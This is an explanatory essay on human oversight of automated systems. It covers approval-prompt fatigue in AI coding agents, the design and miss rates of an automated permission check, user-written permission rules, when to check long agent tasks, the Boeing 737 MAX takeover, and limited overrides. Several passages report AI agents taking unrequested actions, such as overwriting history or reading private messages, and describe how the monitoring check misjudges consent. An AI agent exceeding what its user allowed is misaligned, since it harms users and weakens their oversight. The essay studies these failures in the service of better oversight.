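Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Clicking "deny" was equally easy throughout, so effort can't explain the drop, and habit is a better explanation. But if people who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, part of the drop may reflect which testers were still being asked rather than a change in their behavior.

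Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers had no project of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to be careful and knows which commands are normal in her project, so a careful user's figure may be higher than 13.6%. It would have to be several times higher to match the check.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

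If attention runs out, asking more often can make people less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one design asks about every action, and its tired user refuses 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks so rarely that its user still refuses 17%, but it puts only 60% of the dangerous actions in front of her. The second design stops about 10% of dangerous actions, twice as many as the first, although it never asks about 40% of them. (Both results are poor, which is a reason to look for help beyond the prompt.)

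### The check that replaced most prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained how the automated check decides:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, and so do actions covered by narrow permissions that the user has set.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them.
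3. A second AI model examines everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and then reconsiders more slowly anything it has flagged.

The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

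The slower second look reduces false alarms but lets more bad actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second step raised the share of bad actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

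In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without intending it to overwrite the project's history. The check is therefore weakest at judging what the user meant, which the user knows better. Anthropic wrote that the check should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and repeated this advice in August.

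By then, many people had already stopped reviewing anything. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 13.4% of Kiro's started with every tool trusted. Even an imperfect check is a clear gain for these users. A developer who read every command might be worse off after the change, but the experiment suggests that such developers are rare.

Companies quickly moved away from manual approval in 2026. In April, OpenAI added its automated review to Codex as an option between frequent approval and full access. On 14 August, Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the check as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor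 VS Code. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

Kiro introduced a similar option on 10 November. It approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says its own check blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode.

### Rules that users write in advance

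Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide what to permit before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Yan preregistered the study, filing the predictions and methods before collecting the data.

Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.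 Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model passes on doubtful actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. The gap between them and the group that approved everything was statistically reliable, but after correction for multiple tests the gap between them and the AI-model group was not. The rules also failed to bring either of the benefits that Yan had predicted: they didn't reliably save time, and they matched participants' earlier preferences no better than the AI model did. (Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, but the randomly assigned participants alone gave a similar result.)

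The main reason is that participants rarely used their rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were prompted about. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have interfered with them, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

Ten of the 35 had blocked private information outright, but the assistant still read private messages for 19 people (54%), compared with 35% of those who approved every action. The difference therefore can't be fully explained by stricter participants choosing "never" and leaving only the lenient ones to answer prompts. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already been careful, but this can't be tested with Yan's data. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so, as in Solomon's experiments on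 customised aids, their sense of control was a poor guide to their influence on the result.

People who judged every action blocked far more here than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They answered only 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and seven of these described actions that went beyond the request. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long run of harmless ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. An unrequested action also isn't necessarily harmful, and most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, for example. But the contrast is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human attention.

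### Which actions people want to approve

People don't want to approve every action an agent takes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. The students' wish to be asked averaged 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Trust was 3.10 for the email task and at least 3.80 for the others. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused first.

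The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. A person may accept that the agent did the job well and still regret that it acted without permission. Showing the person a preview before the agent acts might prevent this regret, but improving the output wouldn't.

The importance of the task didn't explain the pattern. The researchers classified checking which file to submit for a final assignment as higher-stakes, yet the wish to be asked was lowest there, at 2.40. The agent only named a file, which the student could check before handing it in, whereas the email went straight to another person and couldn't be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues point out that the two tasks differ in other ways, so they can't say which difference caused the reaction. The email also scored lowest for success, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality.

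People who want approval prompts may also not use them carefully. A student who insists on previewing the first email an agent sends for her may approve the fiftieth without reading it. If users' attention is limited, it makes sense to focus it on actions that reach other people or can't be undone, and to show the finished email rather than the command that sends it.

### When to ask during a long task

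In a long task, an agent can make a mistake at any step and spoil the steps that follow, so the right place for an approval prompt is less obvious than it is for a single action such as sending an email. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise real agents. Six said that being able to take control at any time left them unsure when to check. To catch errors early, they would have had to watch constantly, which defeats the purpose of delegating the task.

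The participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they searched the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it repeated everything from there. Checking earlier takes some time but leaves less to search and repeat.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for one of the tasks in the later experiment, filling an online shopping cart in eight steps. Each step takes 20 seconds and succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the agent makes a mistake in the first four steps, a check at the halfway point saves it from carrying out the last four on a faulty basis and then repeating them. The average saving is

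$$(1 - 0.875^4) \times 4 \times 20 \approx 33 \text{ seconds}$$

so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than that. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the saving would be about three seconds, and checking halfway would probably waste time. The researchers' full model includes the time people spend finding the error, compares all the possible places to check and chooses the fastest schedule.

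In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks at points chosen by a model cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checks at the chosen points. The time savings came mainly from tasks with early errors, where these checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

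Six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error, so participants had much more reason to look carefully at every check than users of a reliable agent do. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare their schedule with approving every step or with free interruption. Because the model counts only time, deleting the wrong file has the same weight as adding the wrong item to a cart if both take equally long to repair. As agents improve, the model will schedule fewer checks, even where a rare mistake would be disastrous. The researchers suggest that future versions include factors other than time and require checks before high-stakes actions.

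### Whether agent design weakens oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better-placed prompts would not fully solve the problem, because the user of an agent has her own work to finish while she authorises actions, judges the agent's choices and foresees their consequences. The agent also produces plans, logs and messages faster than she can read them. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as treating a plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do, or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

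Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. Long periods with little to do dull attention, and people may lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake. Developers could unintentionally make this worse if they count approvals as a sign of success. Training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage people to approve more actions without scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as an effect measured in a deployed agent.

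One objection they consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a running plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up.

The usage data give the objection some support, because experienced users of Claude Code changed how they supervised it. The experiment with planted commands is evidence against it, because people refused fewer of those commands as a session went on. Neither is conclusive. Anthropic compared its check with people answering prompts, not with people watching an agent and free to interrupt it, so nobody knows how many dangerous actions experienced users would stop by interrupting it.

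In February, Anthropic argued against laws that require a person to approve every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its later results support that argument for approval prompts like its own. The company would rather regulators ask whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene, but a higher rate of interruption isn't evidence that they can do so.

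Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include reviewing related actions together, rotating people between tasks, and having someone who doesn't profit from the output approve the actions. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether its overseer notices, and arranging a break or retraining for overseers who don't. Employers could run these tests on people's real projects, both with users who approve an agent's actions and with those who interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the tests would also be workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the oversight.

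## Taking back control in time

A user who interrupts a coding agent can usually leave the half-finished work alone while she thinks. A pilot who switches off an automatic system can't, because the aircraft keeps flying. An emergency stop has done its job once the machine halts, but a takeover has barely begun at that point. The system has to yield, the person has to work out the situation and act, and the action has to take effect. All of this must fit into the time left before harm becomes unavoidable:

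$$t_{\text{yield}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

The flight recorders of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 timed such a takeover to the second. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its MCAS software was conventional flight-control software with fixed rules, not AI. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15, and MCAS acted on the false left reading.

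The pilots could move the stabiliser with electric switches on their control wheels or by turning a trim wheel by hand. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with the cut-out switches. The times below come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. A lower stabiliser position pushes the nose further down.

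| Time | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | The pilots correct with the electric switches | Up to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down again | Down to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The pilots correct again | Up to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
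| 05:40:41 | MCAS gives a third command, and nothing moves | 2.3 |
| 05:41:46 | The captain asks whether the trim works. The first officer says no and offers to try it by hand | Drifting down |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer reports that this isn't working either | Drifting down |
| 05:43:11 | The pilots use the electric switches again, briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down for the last time | 2.3 to 1.0 |

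The system yielded within six seconds of the first officer's call. Another 65 seconds passed before the captain asked about the trim. Nobody can tell how much of that time the pilots spent working out the situation, because they were also pulling on their control columns and talking to air traffic control while stall and overspeed warnings were active. The attempt to turn the wheel lasted eight seconds at most and had no useful effect, so no amount of extra time would have completed the takeover that way.

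The crew's actions also affected how much time they had. While the motor was disconnected, MCAS couldn't move the stabiliser, and the pilots kept the aircraft climbing by pulling back on the control column. When they used the electric switches again, MCAS resumed about five seconds after they stopped correcting it, as it had earlier. The recording ended about 32 seconds after they returned to electric trim.

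According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency that it thought any pilot could manage in seconds. The crew of flight 302 called for the cut-out switches 35 seconds after the first automatic movement. These were the right control, but the crew still could not recover the aircraft.

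### A wheel that was too hard to turn

The cut-out switches disconnected the motor from both the automation and the pilots' electric switches. Stopping the fault therefore also removed the easiest way to correct its effects, and left the crew with only the hand wheel.

According to Aviation Week's account of the investigators' interim report of March 2020, the stabiliser was 2.5 degrees out of position, and correcting it would have taken 40 turns of the wheel. Boeing calculated that the first officer needed a force of 42 to 53 pounds to turn it, roughly the weight of 19 to 24 kilograms. In simulator trials, investigators found the wheel impossible to move at speeds above 220 knots with an error that large, and the aircraft was flying at about 340 knots.

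*Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum that appears to quote the investigators' tests, describes a trial at 340 knots with a smaller error. Participants couldn't turn the wheel with one hand but could with two, and some were surprised at how hard it was. This is weak evidence, but it suggests a practical difficulty, because the captain had asked the first officer to help him pull the nose up, and a pilot who needs both hands to turn the wheel can't also pull on the control column.

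The electric switches were much faster than the wheel. Just before the cut-out, they had moved the stabiliser 1.9 units in about eight seconds. At that rate, roughly ten more seconds would have returned it to its position before MCAS intervened, and the crew might then have needed the wheel very little. Forty turns by hand would take 80 seconds at one turn every two seconds, even if the wheel moved freely. But this calculation is made in hindsight, and the crew had good reason to disconnect the automation quickly because they had just watched it undo their corrections.

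They then seem to have reconnected it for an equally understandable reason. According to the final report, the crew were probably looking for another way to relieve the force on the controls. FlightGlobal reports that the captain said "Put them up", apparently meaning the cut-out switches.

The aircraft's speed added to the design problem. The crew left the engines at take-off thrust, and the speed rose from about 305 to 340 knots while the motor was disconnected, which made the wheel even harder to turn. Slowing down would have helped, but they would have had to lose about 120 knots to reach the investigators' limit of 220.

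France's accident investigators also suggested that the airline had done little more than distribute Boeing's new instructions to its pilots, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments on the investigation because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report.

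The trim wheel would have been easy to see, reach and turn in a test on a parked aircraft, but it became unusable at high speed with the stabiliser far out of position, conditions that a nose-down fault tends to produce. A test of a backup control therefore has to recreate the failure that would make someone need it.

### Who starts the handover

The pilots of flight 302 took control on their own initiative, but some systems can start a handover themselves, for example by taking over a task when they estimate that the operator is overloaded. Researchers call this adaptive automation. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change the system's share of the work.

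An overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help, and every decision about sharing the work adds to the workload. But a system that changes the arrangement without asking may do so while the operator is in the middle of something. Still, having the choice isn't always an advantage. Operators in the 2019 experiment described earlier did better at a level set for them.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 2026 series) compared forced and voluntary handoffs. Twenty-four Army aviators each completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator, in which they had to respond to warning lights, tune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel tanks, all at once. Automation could take over any of these tasks and do it about as well as a novice or slightly better.

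The software estimated workload from the tasks under way, not from physiological measurements. With forced handoffs, it took a task away when the estimate was high and gave it back when the estimate was low, and the aviator had no say. With voluntary handoffs, it changed the colour of a switch to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. The voluntary version was a compromise between adaptive and adaptable automation, because the software still determined when to suggest a handoff. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a handoff.

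The table averages the sessions with and without the panel.

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Noticing the current state of the display, 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Score on the radio task | 44 | 69 | Yes |
| Reported workload, 0 to 100 | 61.6 | 60.8 | No |
| Rated trust in the system's performance, 1 to 7 | 3.95 | 4.19 | No |
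| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 25.6% | 13.0% | Yes |

Aviators who made the decision themselves understood the situation better, without a measurable increase in workload. Part of this gain may be simple memory, because one of the questions used to measure understanding was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember switches they have pressed themselves. These aviators were also slightly worse at reporting what was on the display at that moment. Their performance improved clearly on the radio task but not on the other three.

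Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increase trust, but their evidence is mostly data on where the aviators looked. The aviators gave the system similar ratings whether or not the handoffs were voluntary. With voluntary handoffs, they spent less time checking the fuel task while it was automated, which the researchers interpret as trust. It might equally be complacency, since the automation was built to perform at only about 80%. Aviators who might get the fuel task back without warning also have a good reason to watch it, however much they trust the automation.

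The report's other main conclusion is that the extra panel increased workload and reduced awareness. This is harder to accept. Reported workload was almost the same with and without the panel. Aviators with the panel were worse at understanding the situation but much better at predicting what would happen next, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.21 without it in one kind of session and 0.54 compared with 0.36 in the other. Their multitasking scores also appear to have been higher, if the report's table of averages is read according to its scoring note. The case for hiding the system's reasoning from pilots therefore looks much weaker than the case for letting them decide on handoffs.

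Vogl and colleagues review other experiments that also support voluntary handoffs. In a 1992 experiment, forced takeovers reduced awareness and slowed responses. In work on uncrewed aircraft, forced handoffs led operators to rely less on the automation even when it performed well. These are still simulations, and the Army's experiment had no motion, no danger and only 24 participants. The researchers recommend voluntary handoffs as the default in Army aviation, with forced ones for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

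### Slower after more automation

A handover tends to go worse when the machine has been doing more of the work, regardless of who starts the handover. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They considered four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater when it did more of a given stage or extended to later ones. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when an outcome rises with the degree of automation.

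| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance when the system worked normally and worsened it after a failure. It also reduced workload, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers call the trade-off in performance the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found a much stronger effect in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 between the degree of automation and performance after a failure. They suggest that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose the actions themselves.

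That last figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments in that group measured performance after a failure. Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect, so a delay of one second and a delay of one minute can produce the same correlation. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace, because they think behaviour there emerges from the whole system and can't be deduced from its parts.

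*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) has since measured the delay in a larger experiment, with 204 students acting as air traffic controllers in a simulation. Half had automation that found aircraft on a collision course and changed the altitude of one. The other half had automation that only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. Over 90 minutes, each system dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the students had to catch.

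Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. An aircraft at 510 knots, one of the speeds in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the distance the students had to keep between aircraft. However, both groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts, so the more powerful automation slowed the students but did not clearly make them more likely to fail. The other group raised more false alarms.

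Trust doesn't explain the delay in any simple way. Students trusted the more powerful system more, but when a student's trust rose above her own average, she became more likely to catch the next missed conflict. Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce the result of an earlier experiment by the same group, in which rising trust slowed people down. They raise the possibility that trust rose as students learned to predict the system's behaviour, including its mistakes.

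The effects of workload and fatigue were more consistent. Each one-point rise in a student's workload above her own average, on a ten-point scale, cut the odds of catching a missed conflict by a factor of about 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. This matters for adaptive automation, which typically takes on more work when the operator is overloaded. That may well be the right response, but if the automation then fails, the operator is already less likely to catch the error.

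Leaving one decision to the human can help even when the machine does most of the job. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who kept the final decision to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation.

### Lost practice

Many people attribute poor takeovers to lost practice, since somebody who lets a machine do a job for years may forget how to do it. Vogl and colleagues share this concern and cite a 2022 review by Kayes and Yoon that linked several aviation accidents to people's habit of leaving mental work to automation.

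The idea is plausible, but experiments on returning to manual control can't confirm it. Shortly before using the automation, the students in the air traffic study had spent an hour judging conflicts by eye and half an hour running the simulation by hand. They then used the automation for only an hour and a half. Skills don't fade that quickly, so their 12-second delay must have another cause, most likely that they were paying less attention to the aircraft. Most people in the older experiments were also students, who had no long-standing skill to lose.

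Flight 302 isn't a clear case of lost practice either. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience in total. If the forum post is accurate, the force on the wheel surprised even people taking part in the investigators' tests, so the pilots may never have learned to handle it. Boeing's planned changes after the crash included training on the manual trim wheel.

An operator who has lost track of the situation needs more involvement during the shift, while one who has lost a skill needs regular practice by hand. To find out how much skill operators lose through automation, researchers would have to test the same operators before and after months of automated work and compare them with colleagues who had kept working manually. Until such studies are done, regular manual practice seems a sensible precaution wherever someone may have to take over, but not a substitute for time to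 understand the situation.

### Handing over in stages

A handover can transfer control in stages. Midwood (2026) argues in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* that a system should choose the least intrusive response that will work. If a fighter aircraft's software has weak evidence that the pilot is overloaded, it might only keep monitoring or ask for confirmation. With better evidence, it might simplify the display or postpone a minor task. It would propose taking over a task, or enter a safety mode that the pilot had authorised in advance, only when the evidence was strong and the consequences severe. The pilot should be able to see each change coming and, where possible, reverse it.

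This fits the evidence on handoffs quite well. Small steps give the operator time to rebuild her understanding of the situation, and she can undo one bad step without giving up the help she still wants. On flight 302, the cut-out switches disabled MCAS and the pilots' electric trim together. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have stopped the fault and left the pilots the fastest way to correct it.

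Graded handovers also have a drawback, because every extra level is another mode the operator must recognise. A pilot who is unsure which level is active may be worse off than one with a simple on-off switch. Midwood presents the advantage of graded handovers as a proposition to test, not a finding, and suggests experiments that vary how urgent the situation is, how reliable the automation is and who has authority.

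The exception is when harm is too close to wait for consent. If a collision is two seconds away and the pilot needs three seconds to consent, asking her won't prevent it. A pilot who has lost consciousness can't consent at all. Midwood therefore accepts automatic action without consent in such cases, provided that somebody has authorised it in advance, its scope is limited and the system clearly announces it. Vogl and colleagues add that the pilot should have a quick way to take control back. The exception covers a machine that steps in to prevent harm, but not one that hands a task to an unprepared human two seconds before a collision, since she would still have to go through every step of a takeover.

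Automatic action is also only as reliable as the information it is based on. MCAS moved the stabiliser without the pilots' approval because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and did so again each time they corrected it. If MCAS had been limited to a single movement, the pilots could have restored the stabiliser with their electric switches without MCAS reversing the correction.

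## Whether easier overriding improves results

Being able to override a system in time improves results only if the operator makes a better decision than the system would have. To do that, the operator needs to know something the system doesn't, and to use the control mainly where that knowledge matters. Otherwise, an easier control only helps the operator replace right decisions with wrong ones.

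Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. Three operators each override ten of them.

| How the operator chooses | Wrong decisions overridden | Right decisions overridden | Correct decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| With some useful knowledge | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| With a lot of useful knowledge | 8 | 2 | 96 |

The operator in the middle row is five times as good as chance at finding errors, but her overrides don't improve overall accuracy. If the system were right 98% of the time, she would have to be 25 times as good as chance just to avoid lowering it.

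The break-even point also depends on the stakes. If overriding takes no effort and always works, the earlier threshold for acting gives the share of overrides that must hit wrong decisions for the operator to break even. With $L$ again the loss from a missed error and $W$ the loss from a needless override, it is

$$\frac{W}{L+W}$$

If a missed error and a needless override do equal harm, overriding improves results only when more than half of overrides are correct. If a missed error does five times as much harm, more than a sixth is enough. A nurse who is right in a quarter of her overrides could therefore be doing more good than harm.

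Many people don't override well enough to improve results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events. These results are statistical estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

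An easier control would probably have made most of these judges' decisions worse, but abolishing overrides would have wasted the best judges' knowledge. Studies in other fields also give reason to doubt that easier overriding improves results. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI often failed to beat the better of the two working alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research shows people are unreliable overseers, and that requiring their oversight creates a false sense of security.

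### The vending-machine trial

Employers can also let people override a system but limit how often. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this at a large Chinese retailer that sells about 4,000 products and uses an AI system to decide how to restock its more than 59,000 smart vending machines. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules. Some could not override the system, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine below the level the system had chosen.

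| Rule | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | Down 1.95% | Down 1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | Down 1.28% | No harm found |

Workers who could override without limit left less unsold stock in the machines, but they also removed products that customers would have bought. Limiting overrides kept about two thirds of the reduction in inventory and avoided the loss of sales.

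A hypothetical company sells $1 million of goods a year and earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales. It holds $200,000 of stock, which costs $50,000 a year in storage, spoilage and tied-up money. Compared with banning overrides, allowing them freely would save the company $975 in stock costs but lose it $3,570 in profit, leaving it $2,595 worse off. Limiting overrides would save it $640 in stock costs without losing any profit.

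Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to workers choosing better products to override when they could override only two. Suppose a worker wants to cut six products in one machine. Each good cut saves the company 10 units and each bad one loses it 10. She is right about her two best candidates 80% of the time, so cutting both gains 12 units on average. She is right about the other four only 35% of the time, so cutting them loses 12 units on average. If she makes all six cuts, the average gain is zero, but if she is limited to her best two, it is 12 units.

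The limit works only if workers can tell which candidates are best to override. The researchers tested this by estimating the effect of overriding in the decisions that the assigned rule had changed. The estimates confirmed that workers chose better products to override under the limit.

The gains were largest among experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. This fits the idea that overrides help when workers know something the algorithm doesn't and have a reason to use that knowledge carefully. An algorithm that learns from past sales may also have less data to work with when a product is new. An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), likewise found that managers' overrides significantly reduced profitability overall and that the effect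 varied over a product's life.

Different decisions might justify different limits, depending on the worker's experience and the type of product. In a simulation, a personalised policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the researchers have not tested it on real workers. The trial also restricted only downward overrides, so it provides little evidence on how many times workers should be able to add stock. The limit prevented lost sales, which are much easier to put a price on than missed diagnoses.

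### A limit on number is not a difficult control

A worker with two overrides per machine can still make each of them easily, but an override used on one product can't be used on another, so she has to compare the products. If the company instead made her fill in a form for every override, she would weigh each override against the trouble of filling in the form. This trial therefore doesn't show that employers should make overriding harder.

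The two comparisons can lead to very different choices. The worker's two best cuts are worth 6 units each to the company, but suppose she receives only a tenth of that in pay. A form that takes 1 unit of effort will stop her from making either cut, while a limit of two will allow both. Requiring effort can also make her choices depend on how busy she is, which is unrelated to whether the algorithm is right.

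Limiting the number of overrides can be a problem when errors come in groups. If the system has misjudged ten products in one machine because the building next door has closed, a worker with two overrides has to leave eight of the errors in place. With controls that are difficult to use but not limited in number, a determined operator could correct all ten.

Limited overrides are also harder to use well when cases arrive one at a time. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically, using the example of a caseworker for homeless families. The default recommendation may be an emergency shelter, but she can override it a fixed number of times to send a family to transitional housing, which is more stable but has fewer places. Each time a family arrives, she must decide whether to use an override or save it for a family that might need it more.

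Under such a budget, whether a family gets an override can depend on when it arrives. Suppose the caseworker has one override left, and each family's benefit from it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If one more family will come after this one, she should use the override now only if the benefit exceeds 50, the average she can expect from the next family. If two more will come, she should use it now only if the benefit exceeds 62.5. A family with a benefit of 60 would therefore get the override if it arrived second to last, but not if it arrived one place earlier.

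This may be unavoidable when housing really is scarce, but it would be much harder to defend if the employer had created the scarcity just to make staff choose carefully. Adam Hart's patient should not receive a dangerous dose of fluids just because Hart had already refused two treatments that day.

### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

People can be good at finding a system's errors when their work gives them independent information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in foster care, it labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in",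 and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs to the scores, often by recording a zero where the true value was higher. This created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

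| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory, but not mandatory when recalculated | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15, with a higher recalculated score | Almost 60% |
| Other reports shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, and 43% of the labels that the tool should not have given. They were better at spotting risks that the tool had underestimated. Among reports with the same mid-range scores, they investigated the underestimated ones about twice as often as the others. When investigators then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the others. This makes it less likely that the workers had picked the underestimated reports by luck.

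After the county introduced the tool, workers' choices about which reports to investigate followed its scores more closely, although they investigated about 45% of reports both before and after. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

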